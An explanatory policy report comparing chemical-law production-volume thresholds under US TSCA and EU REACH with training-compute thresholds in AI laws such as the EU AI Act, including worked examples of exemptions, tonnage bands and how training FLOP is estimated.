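# Production-volume exemptions in chemical law and training-compute thresholds in AI law

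## Hazard, exposure and thresholds set by quantity

Production-volume exemptions in chemical law let a company submit less safety data, or go through a shorter review, when it makes or imports a substance in small quantities. Training-compute thresholds in AI law put extra duties on a developer only if training a model took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. No instrument can measure how much harm a new substance or model will do, so legislators used a proxy that a company can find in its own records, kilograms a year for chemicals and operations for AI models.

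### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard is the capacity of a substance to cause harm, whoever comes into contact with it. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches people or the environment. Risk is the expected harm, which depends on both. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals*, an introduction for regulators, gives the formula hazard × exposure = risk.

A hypothetical factory keeps five kilograms of a very toxic liquid in a sealed vessel, where it reacts into another substance. A second company puts 5,000 tonnes a year of a mild skin irritant into shampoo. The liquid has a high hazard and almost no exposure, while the irritant has a low hazard and touches millions of scalps several times a week. The irritant carries the greater risk if the vessel practically never leaks, because some shampoo users will itch while the liquid harms nobody. The liquid carries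 the greater risk if the vessel leaks once a year into a room full of workers, even though each substance's hazard is the same in both cases. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction to Risk Assessment Concepts* similarly explains that heavily diluted acid poses minimal risk to a person who touches it, although the acid's hazardous property has not changed.

Multiplying hazard by exposure is a simplification. Toxicologists work out how an effect grows with the dose, then compare that curve with the exposure they have measured or estimated. Doubling the exposure need not double the harm, and for many substances a small enough dose does no harm. The formula does correctly imply that a substance carries no risk if it has no hazard or reaches nobody. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *About Risk Assessment* states that information is usually limited on one or more of the inputs,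 and that every risk estimate is therefore uncertain to some degree.

Hazard and exposure also require different evidence. Hazard is a property of the substance, so a toxicity test done in one country is valid in another. Exposure depends on working conditions, waste handling and climate, so regulators have to estimate it place by place. The Swedish Chemicals Agency advises regulators who lack measurements to estimate exposure from whatever information they have, such as the volume that companies produce or import and how customers use the substance. The legal thresholds for chemicals make volume a fixed proxy for exposure.

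The terms "hazard" and "exposure" apply imperfectly to AI. A model's hazard is its capacity to cause harm, which depends on its capability, meaning what tests or use show it can do. The nearest equivalent of exposure is reach, the number of people or businesses that use the model. Reach matches exposure less closely than capability matches hazard, because a model can harm people who never use it, for example when it helps someone write a cyberattack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that harm can arise even when a company never releases a model to outside users.

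### Two chemical laws and a count of operations

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gives the EPA authority over industrial chemicals. A company must send the agency a premanufacture notice before it makes a new chemical. If it will make no more than 10,000 kg a year, it can apply instead for a low-volume exemption, which has a shorter review.

The corresponding law in the European Union is REACH, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). It requires companies that make or import a substance to register it and supply data on it. The amount of data required rises through four tonnage bands, starting at one tonne a year. The legislators used volume because, as they wrote in the preamble, volumes "provide an indication of the potential for exposure of man and the environment".

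Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. A thousand of them would need about a year at that pace to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

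### The four parts of a proxy threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. This definition has three parts, which are the quantity measured, the cut-off and the duty that follows. A proxy threshold needs a fourth, the thing that the quantity stands for. Bank and platform law have thresholds with the same structure.

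| Rule | Quantity measured | What it stands for | Cut-off | Duty triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH registration | Tonnes a year per maker or importer | Potential for exposure | 1 tonne, then higher bands | Register the substance and supply data |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Operations used in training | Capability | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks |
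| US Dodd-Frank Act | A bank's total assets | Importance to the financial system | $250 billion | Closer supervision by the Federal Reserve |
| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | Influence of a platform | 45 million | Assess systemic risks |

It helps to distinguish a threshold's cut-off, its proxy and the duty it triggers, because critics often mean to criticise one but make an argument against another. Someone who thinks 10²⁵ is too low objects to the cut-off, and a higher figure would settle the matter. No figure would satisfy someone who thinks compute is a poor indicator of capability, because that objection is to the proxy. A third critic may accept both the cut-off and the proxy but find the duty too heavy.

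The table's second column is also a simplification, because a quantity may stand for two things at once. In REACH, the European Parliament and Council tied duties to volume partly because a company that sells large amounts can better afford testing, a reason unrelated to exposure. Compute has a similar double use, since a developer that can pay for a very large training run can presumably also pay for a safety evaluation.

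The practical tests that Bommasani and colleagues propose for any metric help explain why legislators choose such quantities. The tests are how early the metric is known, how well people agree on measuring it, and whether outsiders can check it. A chemical company has a sales forecast before the plant runs. An AI developer estimates its compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips, and the data centre operator can confirm the figure later. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release, so neither can trigger a duty that should apply throughout development.

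### Catching the harmless and missing the dangerous

Risk mostly varies by degrees, but a cut-off sorts cases into only two groups. Any proxy threshold will therefore cover some harmless cases, which Heim and Koessler call being overinclusive, and miss some dangerous ones, which makes it underinclusive.

Suppose a regulator faces 1,000 substances, of which 50 are dangerous. A volume cut-off catches 200 substances, 30 of them dangerous, so 170 harmless substances go through the procedure and 20 dangerous ones escape it. If the regulator lowers the cut-off until it catches 500 substances, including, say, 42 of the dangerous ones, only 8 dangerous substances escape, but companies do the paperwork for 458 harmless ones. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs a quantity that correlates more closely with danger, or a second measurement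 to use alongside volume.

Whether a threshold misclassifies a substance depends on whether quantity is meant as a proxy for exposure or for risk. The shampoo ingredient, at 5,000 tonnes a year, falls in the highest REACH band. That is correct for exposure, since a great deal of it reaches people, but it is a false alarm for risk. The toxic liquid, at five kilograms, falls below the lowest band, which is also correct for exposure as long as the liquid stays in its vessel. If someone sprays the same five kilograms in a greenhouse, the rule misses a serious risk. Production volume could therefore be an excellent proxy for exposure and still a poor one for risk, and good data on how well it tracks exposure would not show how well it tracks risk. Similarly, training compute could be a good proxy for capability and still a poor one for risk.

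### Thresholds that start an inquiry

How much the errors matter depends on the duty that the threshold triggers. Some thresholds decide the outcome. US law limits lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part of a children's product, so a toy with 150 fails even if no child ever chews it. Crossing other thresholds only requires someone to look more closely, and that review decides what happens.

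Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to prompt further inquiry, serving as an "initial filter" that picks out models for notification, testing and risk assessment. They argue that compute correlates with loss (a measure of a model's prediction errors), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that none of these correlations is perfect. In the simplest statistical model, with a correlation of 0.8 at every link and unrelated errors, compute and risk would correlate at only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Because compute is a crude proxy for risk, they think the duties it triggers should be less costly and less final than those based on better proxies. They would let compute alone trigger a few precautions, such as guarding a model against theft, provided that the developer may drop them if testing shows the model to be safe.

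In support, they cite three filters from other fields. The first is the number of users under the Digital Services Act. The second is in the EU's data protection regulation, which requires an impact assessment from anyone who processes personal data "on a large scale"; member states set the figure, and most count the people whose data is involved. The third, from the EPA, is a detailed example of how a filter works.

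The EPA's *Ecotox Thresholds* (1996) is a bulletin for staff of Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. A site may hold dozens of pollutants, too many to study in depth. The site manager therefore compares the highest concentration found of each pollutant with a benchmark for that pollutant in water or sediment. If the concentration is lower than the benchmark, the manager can generally set the pollutant aside, unless something else about the site gives cause for concern. If it is higher, further investigation follows, for instance to find out whether the contamination is widespread or limited to a few hot spots. The agency stated that the benchmarks "are not regulatory criteria, site-specific cleanup standards, or remediation goals".

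The bulletin gives examples of both kinds of error. Natural background levels of some metals exceed the benchmark at certain sites, though local wildlife has adapted to them and comes to no harm. The benchmarks can also miss dangers because they cover only direct poisoning, and the EPA warned that they may not be low enough for methyl mercury, PCBs, DDT and dioxins, which build up along the food chain. The agency deliberately favoured false alarms over misses. It used the maximum reading at a site, and for the sediment criteria it took the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval as the benchmark. This makes sense for a filter, because further investigation can correct a false alarm, but a pollutant that falls below the benchmark is not investigated, so the filter's result is final.

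The bulletin is only a partial precedent for compute thresholds, because its benchmarks already reflect knowledge of each pollutant's hazard. In fresh water of standard hardness, for example, the benchmark for cadmium is a hundredth of the one for zinc. The concentration at the site also provides something close to a measure of exposure. Tonnage bands, by contrast, are the same for every substance, and the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations is the same for every general-purpose model. The two European precedents count people, so they measure reach. The three examples support a two-step design, in which a simple screen is followed by a closer assessment, but they offer no evidence on whether compute is good enough for the first step.

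The two-step design has wide support. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as an easily applied first screen. *Beyond Training* (2026) also accepts compute as a pre-screen at the training stage, but denies that it can govern what happens to a model afterwards.

### Volume for exposure, compute for capability

People have compared chemical law with AI law before. The blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* applied REACH's principle of "no data no market" to AI and described how developers might register their systems, test them by agreed methods and share the results. It sorted AI by application, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, and did not discuss size.

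The two bodies of law are most alike in their use of size, and both are fairly explicit about what it stands for. In REACH, volume indicates potential exposure. *Recital 111* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) also analyses cumulative compute as a proxy for capability.

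The comparison therefore depends on whether production volume is as good a proxy for exposure as training compute is said to be for capability, and on whether the two relationships are of the same kind.

Researchers can measure how closely the tonnes produced of a substance correlate with the amounts found in people's bodies, and how closely training FLOP correlates with test scores. The reasons for these correlations differ. Leaving natural sources aside, people cannot take in more of a substance than companies have made, so production volume sets a physical upper limit on exposure, even if actual exposure is far lower. Compute is an input to training and sets no such limit on capability. As Heim and Koessler acknowledge, better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. The two proxies also represent different factors in the risk formula, which multiplies hazard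 by exposure. Production volume is a proxy for exposure, while compute is a proxy for capability, which belongs with hazard.

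## How TSCA and REACH tie duties to production volume

In the United States, TSCA requires a full review of a new chemical by default but shortens that review if the company will make only a small amount. REACH, the European Union's law, instead starts with a short list of required tests and adds more as the volume grows.

### A new chemical under TSCA

A chemical counts as new if it is not on the TSCA Inventory, the EPA's list of substances already in US commerce. Anyone who wants to make or import a new chemical must send the agency a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. The notice identifies the substance, its impurities and its by-products. It also gives the planned volume, the uses, and what the company knows about releases and the workers who will handle the substance.

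According to the EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), the company must submit the health and environmental data in its possession or control, and describe any other data that it knows of or can reasonably find. It does not have to run any tests beforehand, so a notice for an untested substance can be complete without any toxicity results. EPA scientists then have to estimate the hazard, mostly by comparing the molecule with similar, tested ones.

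The agency must end its review with one of five determinations.

| EPA's determination | What follows |
|---|---|
| The substance presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA restricts or prohibits it |
| The information is too thin for a reasoned evaluation | The EPA issues an order that restricts the substance, often until the company supplies data |
| The substance may present an unreasonable risk, and the information is not sufficient to settle the matter | The EPA issues an order, as above |
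| The company will make substantial quantities, and either substantial amounts will enter the environment or many people will come into contact with the substance | The EPA issues an order, as above |
| The substance is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start production |

Under the fourth determination, the EPA can restrict a new chemical without any evidence of hazard if the chemical will be produced in large volumes and the agency also expects substantial releases or human exposure.

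The EPA has 90 days for the review and can extend this to 180. Until 2016, a company could start production when the period ran out, unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk. The Lautenberg Act, which amended TSCA, ended this, and a company must now wait for the EPA's determination even if the deadline passes. If the EPA misses the deadline, it generally has to refund the fee and must still make a determination.

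Most new chemicals come out of the review with restrictions. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm specialising in chemical regulation, calculated that 84 percent of the determinations in fiscal year 2025 led to some kind of regulation. An order might require workers to wear gloves, or forbid releases to rivers. The company can submit test results afterwards, and the EPA may then lift any restriction that the results make unnecessary, so testing under TSCA often comes after the review.

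When production begins, the EPA adds the substance to the Inventory. Other companies can then make it without submitting a premanufacture notice of their own, as long as they follow any limits the agency has set on its use.

### The low-volume exemption

Section 723.50 of the federal environmental regulations sets the conditions for the low-volume exemption, including the cap of 10,000 kg a year. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, under the title *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year*.

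The company applies on the premanufacture notice form. EPA staff take two or three days to check that the application is complete, and a 30-day review follows. As with the full notice, the company submits the test data it already has and need not produce more. It may leave out figures for worker exposure and environmental releases if it does not know them or cannot readily find them. In that case the EPA generally uses "bounding estimates", which assume an exposure higher than that of the most exposed person in the population.

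The agency makes a similar worst-case assumption about volume. By default, it assesses applicants as if they will make the full 10,000 kg each year. A company that plans to make only 2,000 kg can ask to be assessed at that figure, which may help if the substance looks worrying at the higher volume. The company binds itself to 2,000 kg by ticking a box on the form, and it needs a new approval to make more.

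Even when the volume is small, the EPA must refuse the exemption if, under the expected conditions of use, the substance or anything it breaks down into may cause serious acute effects, serious chronic effects such as cancer or birth defects, or significant environmental damage. Since 2025 the rule has also excluded PFAS, a family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals, and some other persistent and toxic substances. The five kilograms of very toxic liquid in the earlier example would easily meet the volume limit, but the company would still have to persuade the EPA that the sealed vessel prevents serious effects.

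The legal standard for an exemption is in one respect stricter than the standard for a full review. The EPA clears a substance after a premanufacture notice if it is "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk, but to grant an exemption it must find that the substance "will not present" one. It has to make that finding in a third of the time, and possibly with less information about exposure. Conservative assumptions about volume and exposure help it do so. The EPA can also declare a substance ineligible if questions about toxicity or exposure need more than 30 days to resolve, and the company must then file a full notice or submit a new application that answers the concerns.

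An approved exemption also carries conditions for as long as production continues. The company must generally keep to the sites, uses and protective controls described in its application, since the same quantity could lead to much higher exposure elsewhere. If it said it would make pellets, for example, it cannot simply switch to a powder that workers might inhale. It has 15 working days to report any new information suggesting that the substance may not qualify. The EPA can withdraw an exemption, and a company that failed to act in good faith then has seven days to stop production.

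The exemption also applies only to the company that requested it. The substance stays off the Inventory, so a second company that wants to make it needs its own approval. Before granting another low-volume exemption for the substance, the EPA must consider the combined volume and the resulting exposure.

### From 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms

The exemption first took effect in August 1985 with a cap of 1,000 kg a year. The EPA proposed a higher cap in February 1993, held public hearings that April, and raised the cap to 10,000 kg a year in a rule that took effect in May 1995.

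The EPA's main reasons for raising the cap to 10,000 kg were to reduce paperwork for companies and the agency and to let lower-risk chemicals reach the market sooner (EPA, 1995). These reasons would support a cap of 5,000 or 20,000 kg about as well. The EPA relied on the 30-day review and the binding conditions to keep the risk acceptable, so the case for safety depends much more on the review than on the size of the cap.

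The EPA expected larger volumes to require more evidence, and it asked applicants for more information than before. Several companies and trade groups objected that the burden would lead applicants to go back to filing full premanufacture notices. The EPA dropped some of its proposed requirements but kept others, partly because of its experience with the old exemption. Between June 1992 and January 1993, over 12 percent of applications had stalled during review because the agency needed more information on exposure, releases or worker protection. It expected more delays at higher volumes if it did not ask for this information at the start.

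Companies that already held an exemption at 1,000 kg could keep it on the old terms. Those that wanted to make more had to apply again, and the EPA reassessed the risk at the higher volume.

### An exemption that tests exposure directly

The 1995 rule also created a low release and exposure exemption, which has no volume limit. A company can make thousands of tonnes under it if hardly any of the substance reaches people or the environment at any stage from manufacture to disposal. The review again takes 30 days, and the EPA can refuse a hazardous substance on the same grounds.

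| Who or what comes into contact with the substance | Limit |
|---|---|
| Consumers and the general public | No skin contact, and no inhalation apart from the permitted incinerator emissions |
| Drinking water | No more than 1 milligram per person a year |
| Workers | No skin contact or inhalation, which adequate protective controls can satisfy |
| Rivers and lakes | No more than 1 part per billion, unless data support a higher level |
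| Air, from incineration | An annual average of no more than 1 microgram per cubic metre |
| Land and groundwater | No releases, unless the company shows that the substance will hardly move into groundwater |

The river limit of one part per billion is about one microgram per litre, so a person who drinks two litres of water at that limit every day takes in about 0.73 milligrams a year, which is below the drinking-water limit of one milligram. The EPA therefore presumes that a company meeting the river limit also meets the drinking-water limit.

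Incinerating a large volume of a substance can cause little exposure, because the smoke spreads out before anyone breathes it. To estimate the concentration in the air, a company multiplies the kilograms released per day by the number of release days per year, and then by 9.68 × 10⁻⁶. The limit is one microgram per cubic metre, which permits a release of about 103,000 kg a year. An incinerator could therefore emit ten times as much of a substance as a company may make under the low-volume exemption, and still stay within the limit.

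This exemption relies on the company's own estimate of exposure rather than a proxy, which makes it more accurate than a volume cap but harder to use. To show that no consumer will touch a substance, the company must trace it through every customer's factory to disposal. To show that the substance will not reach groundwater, the company may also have to pay for tests of how it behaves in soil.

Estimating exposure directly still does not account for hazard. The EPA warned applicants that the exemption's "principal focus" is release and exposure, and that the agency generally cannot review extensive toxicity data in 30 days. It advised companies with a lot of such data to consider submitting a full premanufacture notice.

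### Approval before production since January 2025

For most of the exemption's history, a company could begin production after the 30 days unless the EPA had objected. Since an amendment took effect on 17 January 2025, a company using either exemption may start only after the EPA has notified it that the substance qualifies. The EPA made the change to be more certain that exempt chemicals would not present an unreasonable risk.

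The change also shifted the burden of delay from the public to the company. A slow review could let a dangerous substance onto the market under the old rule. Now the company loses sales while it waits, so the size of the EPA's backlog matters to every applicant.

The same amendment set out in more detail what companies must include in their notices, because EPA staff often have to redo a risk assessment when information arrives late. The agency estimated that the full set of changes would save it about $1.1 million a year and cost industry about $200,000.

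### How many exemptions, and how long the queue

Companies used to file more premanufacture notices than applications for low-volume exemptions, but the exemption is now the more common choice. From 1979 to June 2016 they submitted 40,151 notices and 13,267 exemption applications, or about three to one, according to the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The exemption did not exist for the first six of those years. On a page about avoidable repeat work, the EPA now puts low-volume exemptions at about 60 percent of yearly submissions under section 5, the part of TSCA that covers new chemicals.

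The EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* gives a total of about 500 notices and applications a year, which implies about 300 low-volume exemptions and 200 other submissions. In fiscal years 2010 to 2015, companies sent an average of 617 premanufacture notices alone a year. Low-volume exemptions have become a larger share of submissions largely because companies now send fewer premanufacture notices.

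Reviews often take much longer than 30 days. If 300 applications arrive each year and each takes a month, about 25 should be open at any time. The EPA had 137 exemption cases open on 1 April 2025, more than five times as many, though this count includes low-release and test-marketing exemptions and 18 cases that were waiting for the company to act. In August, the EPA (2025) announced that it had completed 106 risk assessments for low-volume exemptions in two months, roughly twice the number of new applications that arrive in that time.

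The EPA's overall queue remained long in 2026. The *TSCA Mid-Year Update* from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond reported a backlog of 571 section 5 submissions on 1 June, down from 584 in January but still more than a year's worth. The firm noted that the EPA was exceeding both the 90-day and the 30-day review periods. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, counted 453 new chemicals under review in 2026 and classed 416 of them as backlog, meaning they had passed their deadline. The two totals differ, but both suggest that late reviews are normal.

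A long queue weakens the incentive the exemption was meant to create. A company accepts a cap on its output and a fixed list of uses in return for a quick decision. If the decision takes many months, the company loses that benefit, although it may still wait less than for a full review, which Bergeson & Campbell described as taking several years on average.

### The 2026 drafts to amend TSCA

Congress looked at TSCA in 2026 because of the backlog and because the EPA's authority to charge companies for its reviews was due to expire on 30 September. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a House subcommittee released a discussion draft on 15 January, and the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works released another on 26 February. Both drafts would have renewed the fees, and each went to a committee hearing within about a week.

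The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) covered several parts of the statute and began by rewriting the definition of "conditions of use", the circumstances of manufacture and use that the EPA considers when it assesses a chemical. The Senate draft focused on the review of new chemicals and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026), would also have extended the fees by 20 years. A committee summary quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* called the current process "both uncertain and costly".

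The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) explained that industry wanted faster and more predictable reviews, while some environmental groups argued that the 2016 amendments were still too new to reopen. By July, senators from both parties were negotiating a narrower bill, according to the Vinyl Institute's *Senate Workload and Procedural Hurdles Cloud the Outlook for TSCA* (2026). Toxic-Free Future (2026) and other campaign organisations asked the Senate committee to hold another hearing before voting on any text.

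With elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and extended the fees only until 11 December 2026, as Bergeson reported in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Democrats then won both chambers of the Congress that begins in 2027. Aidala judged in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees, because they bring in revenue, but would probably not change the substance of the law.

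An EPA regulation sets the 10,000 kg cap, so the agency could change it through a new rule, as it did in 1995.

### The four tonnage bands of REACH

Companies register their substances with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), but registration is not an approval. ECHA has three weeks to check that the file is complete, without judging the quality of the data, and the company may begin production if it hears no objection. The agency later examines a sample of files more closely and can demand missing studies. Since 2020 this sample has had to include at least 20 percent of all files.

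REACH relies on companies to produce the evidence about their chemicals. Article 12 sets how much they must provide at each volume, and Annexes VII to X list the tests. The requirements accumulate, so a company making 100 tonnes a year must meet those in Annexes VII, VIII and IX.

| Tonnes a year | Main health tests added | Main environmental tests added | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more (Annex VII) | Skin and eye irritation in laboratory cultures, skin allergy, gene mutation in bacteria, toxicity of a single swallowed dose | Short-term toxicity to water fleas, growth of algae, ready biodegradability | Registration file with physical and chemical properties |
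| 10 or more (Annex VIII) | Genetic damage in mammalian cells, a single dose by a second route, a 28-day repeated-dose study, screening for effects on reproduction | Short-term toxicity to fish, effects on sewage bacteria, breakdown in water | Chemical safety report |
| 100 or more (Annex IX) | A 90-day repeated-dose study, effects on the unborn young of one species | Long-term toxicity to water fleas and fish, build-up in fish, breakdown in water, soil and sediment, short-term effects on soil life | Testing proposals for ECHA to approve |
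| 1,000 or more (Annex X) | A reproduction study that follows the offspring, effects on the unborn young of a second species, a cancer study in some cases | Long-term effects on soil and sediment organisms, and sometimes on birds | Testing proposals for ECHA to approve |

The tests become longer and use more animals with each higher band. At one tonne, most of the health tests cover damage that appears soon after contact, such as a burn or a rash. The bacterial test is an exception, because a substance that causes mutations may also cause cancer years later. A company must test for harm that builds up over weeks only from 10 tonnes, and for harm that builds up over months only from 100 tonnes.

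This order makes sense if volume is a good proxy for exposure. A substance that reaches many people every day for years can cause chronic harm, so its maker should test for it. The order makes less sense for a substance that a few workers handle daily for years. Their exposure may be as long and heavy as anyone's exposure to a high-volume chemical, but the small total volume puts the substance in a band that does not require a long study.

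The annexes allow many exceptions. A company can omit a test if it has good evidence from a closely related substance, or if the test is technically impossible. It can also omit some of the longer studies if it shows that exposure is absent or insignificant throughout the substance's life. REACH therefore lets a company replace production volume with a direct assessment of exposure, much as TSCA's second exemption does.

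#### The chemical safety report

At 10 tonnes a year or more, a company must also write a chemical safety report. The company first assesses the hazard and tries to find a dose at which the substance should not harm people and a concentration at which it should not harm wildlife. If the substance meets the legal criteria for certain hazards, or is persistent, accumulates in living things and is toxic, the company must then estimate exposure for every use.

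The company then compares the two figures. Suppose workers can safely breathe air with 5 milligrams of a solvent per cubic metre, and the company estimates that the air in a customer's paint shop contains 2 milligrams. The ratio is 0.4, which is below one, so the company may conclude that the use is adequately controlled. If the estimate were 8 milligrams, the company would have to recommend better ventilation or advise against the use. The customer receives these instructions with the safety data sheet, the document that suppliers provide with hazardous chemicals.

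Crossing 10 tonnes therefore increases the number of tests and also requires the company to combine hazard and exposure into an estimate of risk, instead of mainly reporting hazard.

#### Testing proposals from 100 tonnes

A company that lacks the data required by Annex IX or X must send ECHA a testing proposal and wait for the agency to decide whether the study is necessary before ordering it. If the test would use vertebrate animals, ECHA first publishes the proposal and gives outsiders 45 days to submit existing data that might make the test unnecessary. The company may continue to sell the substance while the agency decides and the laboratory runs the test, so at 100 tonnes, registration can precede the evidence by years.

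#### Reduced duties between 1 and 10 tonnes

REACH exempts some substances in the lowest band, 1 to 10 tonnes, from most of Annex VII. The exemption covers "phase-in" substances, broadly those already on the European market before REACH, unless they meet one of two criteria in Annex III. For an exempt substance, a company must submit only data on physical and chemical properties, plus whatever other data it already has.

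A substance meets the first criterion if there are signs that it causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or that it is very persistent and accumulates in living things. It meets the second if it has scattered uses, for instance in consumer products, and there are signs that it belongs in any of the legal classes of health or environmental hazard. A company can look for such signs with computer models that predict toxicity from a molecule's structure.

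Annex III distinguishes between substances more finely than the tonnage bands do, because it combines rough indicators of hazard and exposure. A severe suspected hazard triggers the full set of tests whatever the use, while a milder one does so only if many people are likely to come into contact with the substance. But the criteria depend on predictions, so they may miss a hazardous substance that nobody knows anything about.

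### The older European thresholds

REACH replaced a system with much lower thresholds for new substances. Under a 1967 directive, as amended in 1979 and 1992, a substance was new if it had not been on the European market by September 1981. A company had to notify the authorities and supply a small set of data from 10 kg a year, more data from 100 kg, and a full "base set" of tests from one tonne. The base set included a 28-day repeated-dose study and a test on fish, both of which REACH requires only from 10 tonnes.

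The roughly 100,000 substances already on the market had no comparable duties, even if companies made thousands of tonnes of them. The directive therefore required data on small quantities of a new dye but left widely used solvents largely untested. REACH removed most of this difference by extending registration to the old substances, in stages that ended in 2018, and raising the first threshold for new ones from 10 kg to one tonne.

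The legislators thus raised the threshold for new substances by a factor of 100 because the system had to handle more substances, although the relationship between a kilogram and a person's exposure had not changed. The EPA's increase from 1,000 to 10,000 kg in 1995 was also meant to save reviewing effort. In both cases the cut-off depended heavily on how much work companies and regulators could manage.

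### The revision of REACH

In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the European Commission promised to revise REACH. It wanted enough data to identify every carcinogen made in or imported into the EU, whatever the volume. Testing for carcinogenicity would then no longer have depended on tonnage.

The Commission first planned its proposal to revise REACH for 2022, then for 2023 and later for the end of 2025, by which time it was presenting the revision largely as a simplification. In September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative opinion on the draft assessment, and the Commission missed the end-of-2025 date too. Any change to Article 12 needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. As of December 2026, companies still register under the four tonnage bands set in 2006.

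The Commission can amend the annexes that set the tests for each band with the help of a committee of member states, without a full legislative procedure. The EU can therefore change the tests more easily than the volume at which a band begins.

### Five tonnes under both laws

Suppose a company invents a printing-ink additive and plans to make 5 tonnes a year in Ohio and another 5 in Germany. The substance is new in both places, and nobody has tested it.

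In Ohio, the company applies for a low-volume exemption, since its 5,000 kg is half the 10,000 kg cap. It submits no toxicity data because it has none. EPA scientists compare the molecule with similar ones and estimate how much of it print-shop workers might inhale. They assume an output of 10,000 kg unless the company has committed to a limit of 5,000 kg. If they find reason to suspect serious harm, they refuse the exemption. If they approve it, the company may make the additive at the site and for the use it described. It cannot start until it receives approval, which may take much longer than 30 days.

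In Germany the company must first carry out or buy the tests in Annex VII, which show whether the additive irritates skin, causes allergies, causes mutations in bacteria or poisons water fleas. It does not need a chemical safety report, because 5 tonnes is below the 10-tonne threshold. It can start production three weeks after submitting a complete file, without waiting for ECHA to judge whether the additive is safe. It may also sell the additive for other purposes without a new application, though it must keep its registration up to date and other EU laws may restrict particular uses.

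The American regulator has thus reviewed the substance without test results, while the European one has received test results but not examined them closely. Which system protects people better depends on the substance. If the additive causes a skin allergy that its structure does not suggest, the European test would probably reveal it and the American review might miss it. If its structure closely resembles that of a known carcinogen, an EPA chemist would probably object. In Germany, the main cancer-related test required at this volume is the one on bacteria, which misses carcinogens that do not cause mutations.

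If the additive were instead an old substance, it would already be on the TSCA Inventory, and the company could normally make 5 tonnes, or 5,000, in Ohio without a premanufacture notice. In Germany, registering 5 tonnes would require only physical and chemical data, unless the substance met one of the Annex III criteria.

If a company makes 5 tonnes a year of an additive that damages the liver after several months of exposure, neither law requires it to run the study most likely to reveal the damage. REACH requires a 90-day study only from 100 tonnes a year. Under TSCA, the EPA would have to suspect the damage from what it knows about similar molecules.

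## How AI laws use training compute

An AI developer has to estimate its training compute, whereas a chemical company can weigh its output. The developer can base the estimate on the chips it used and how long they ran, or on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Laws in the European Union, the United States and South Korea impose duties based on this estimate.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

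Erben and colleagues, who wrote their 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describe both methods. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is usually between 20 and 60 percent when developers train language models, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. The peak speed depends on the number format. A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the developer has to use the peak speed for the format it trained with.

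The second method needs no information about chips. A model's parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and a token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. For every token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. This gives a simple rule:

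training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 3.8 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but only 38 percent of the 10²⁶ operations used as the threshold in the California and New York laws. With the same number of parameters, training would have reached the EU threshold at about 4.1 trillion tokens and the American one at about 41 trillion.

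The hardware method gives a similar answer. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, they would perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in about 67 days. At 20 percent, they would take 134 days, so an outsider who knows the chips and the dates but not the utilisation can only give a wide range for the total compute.

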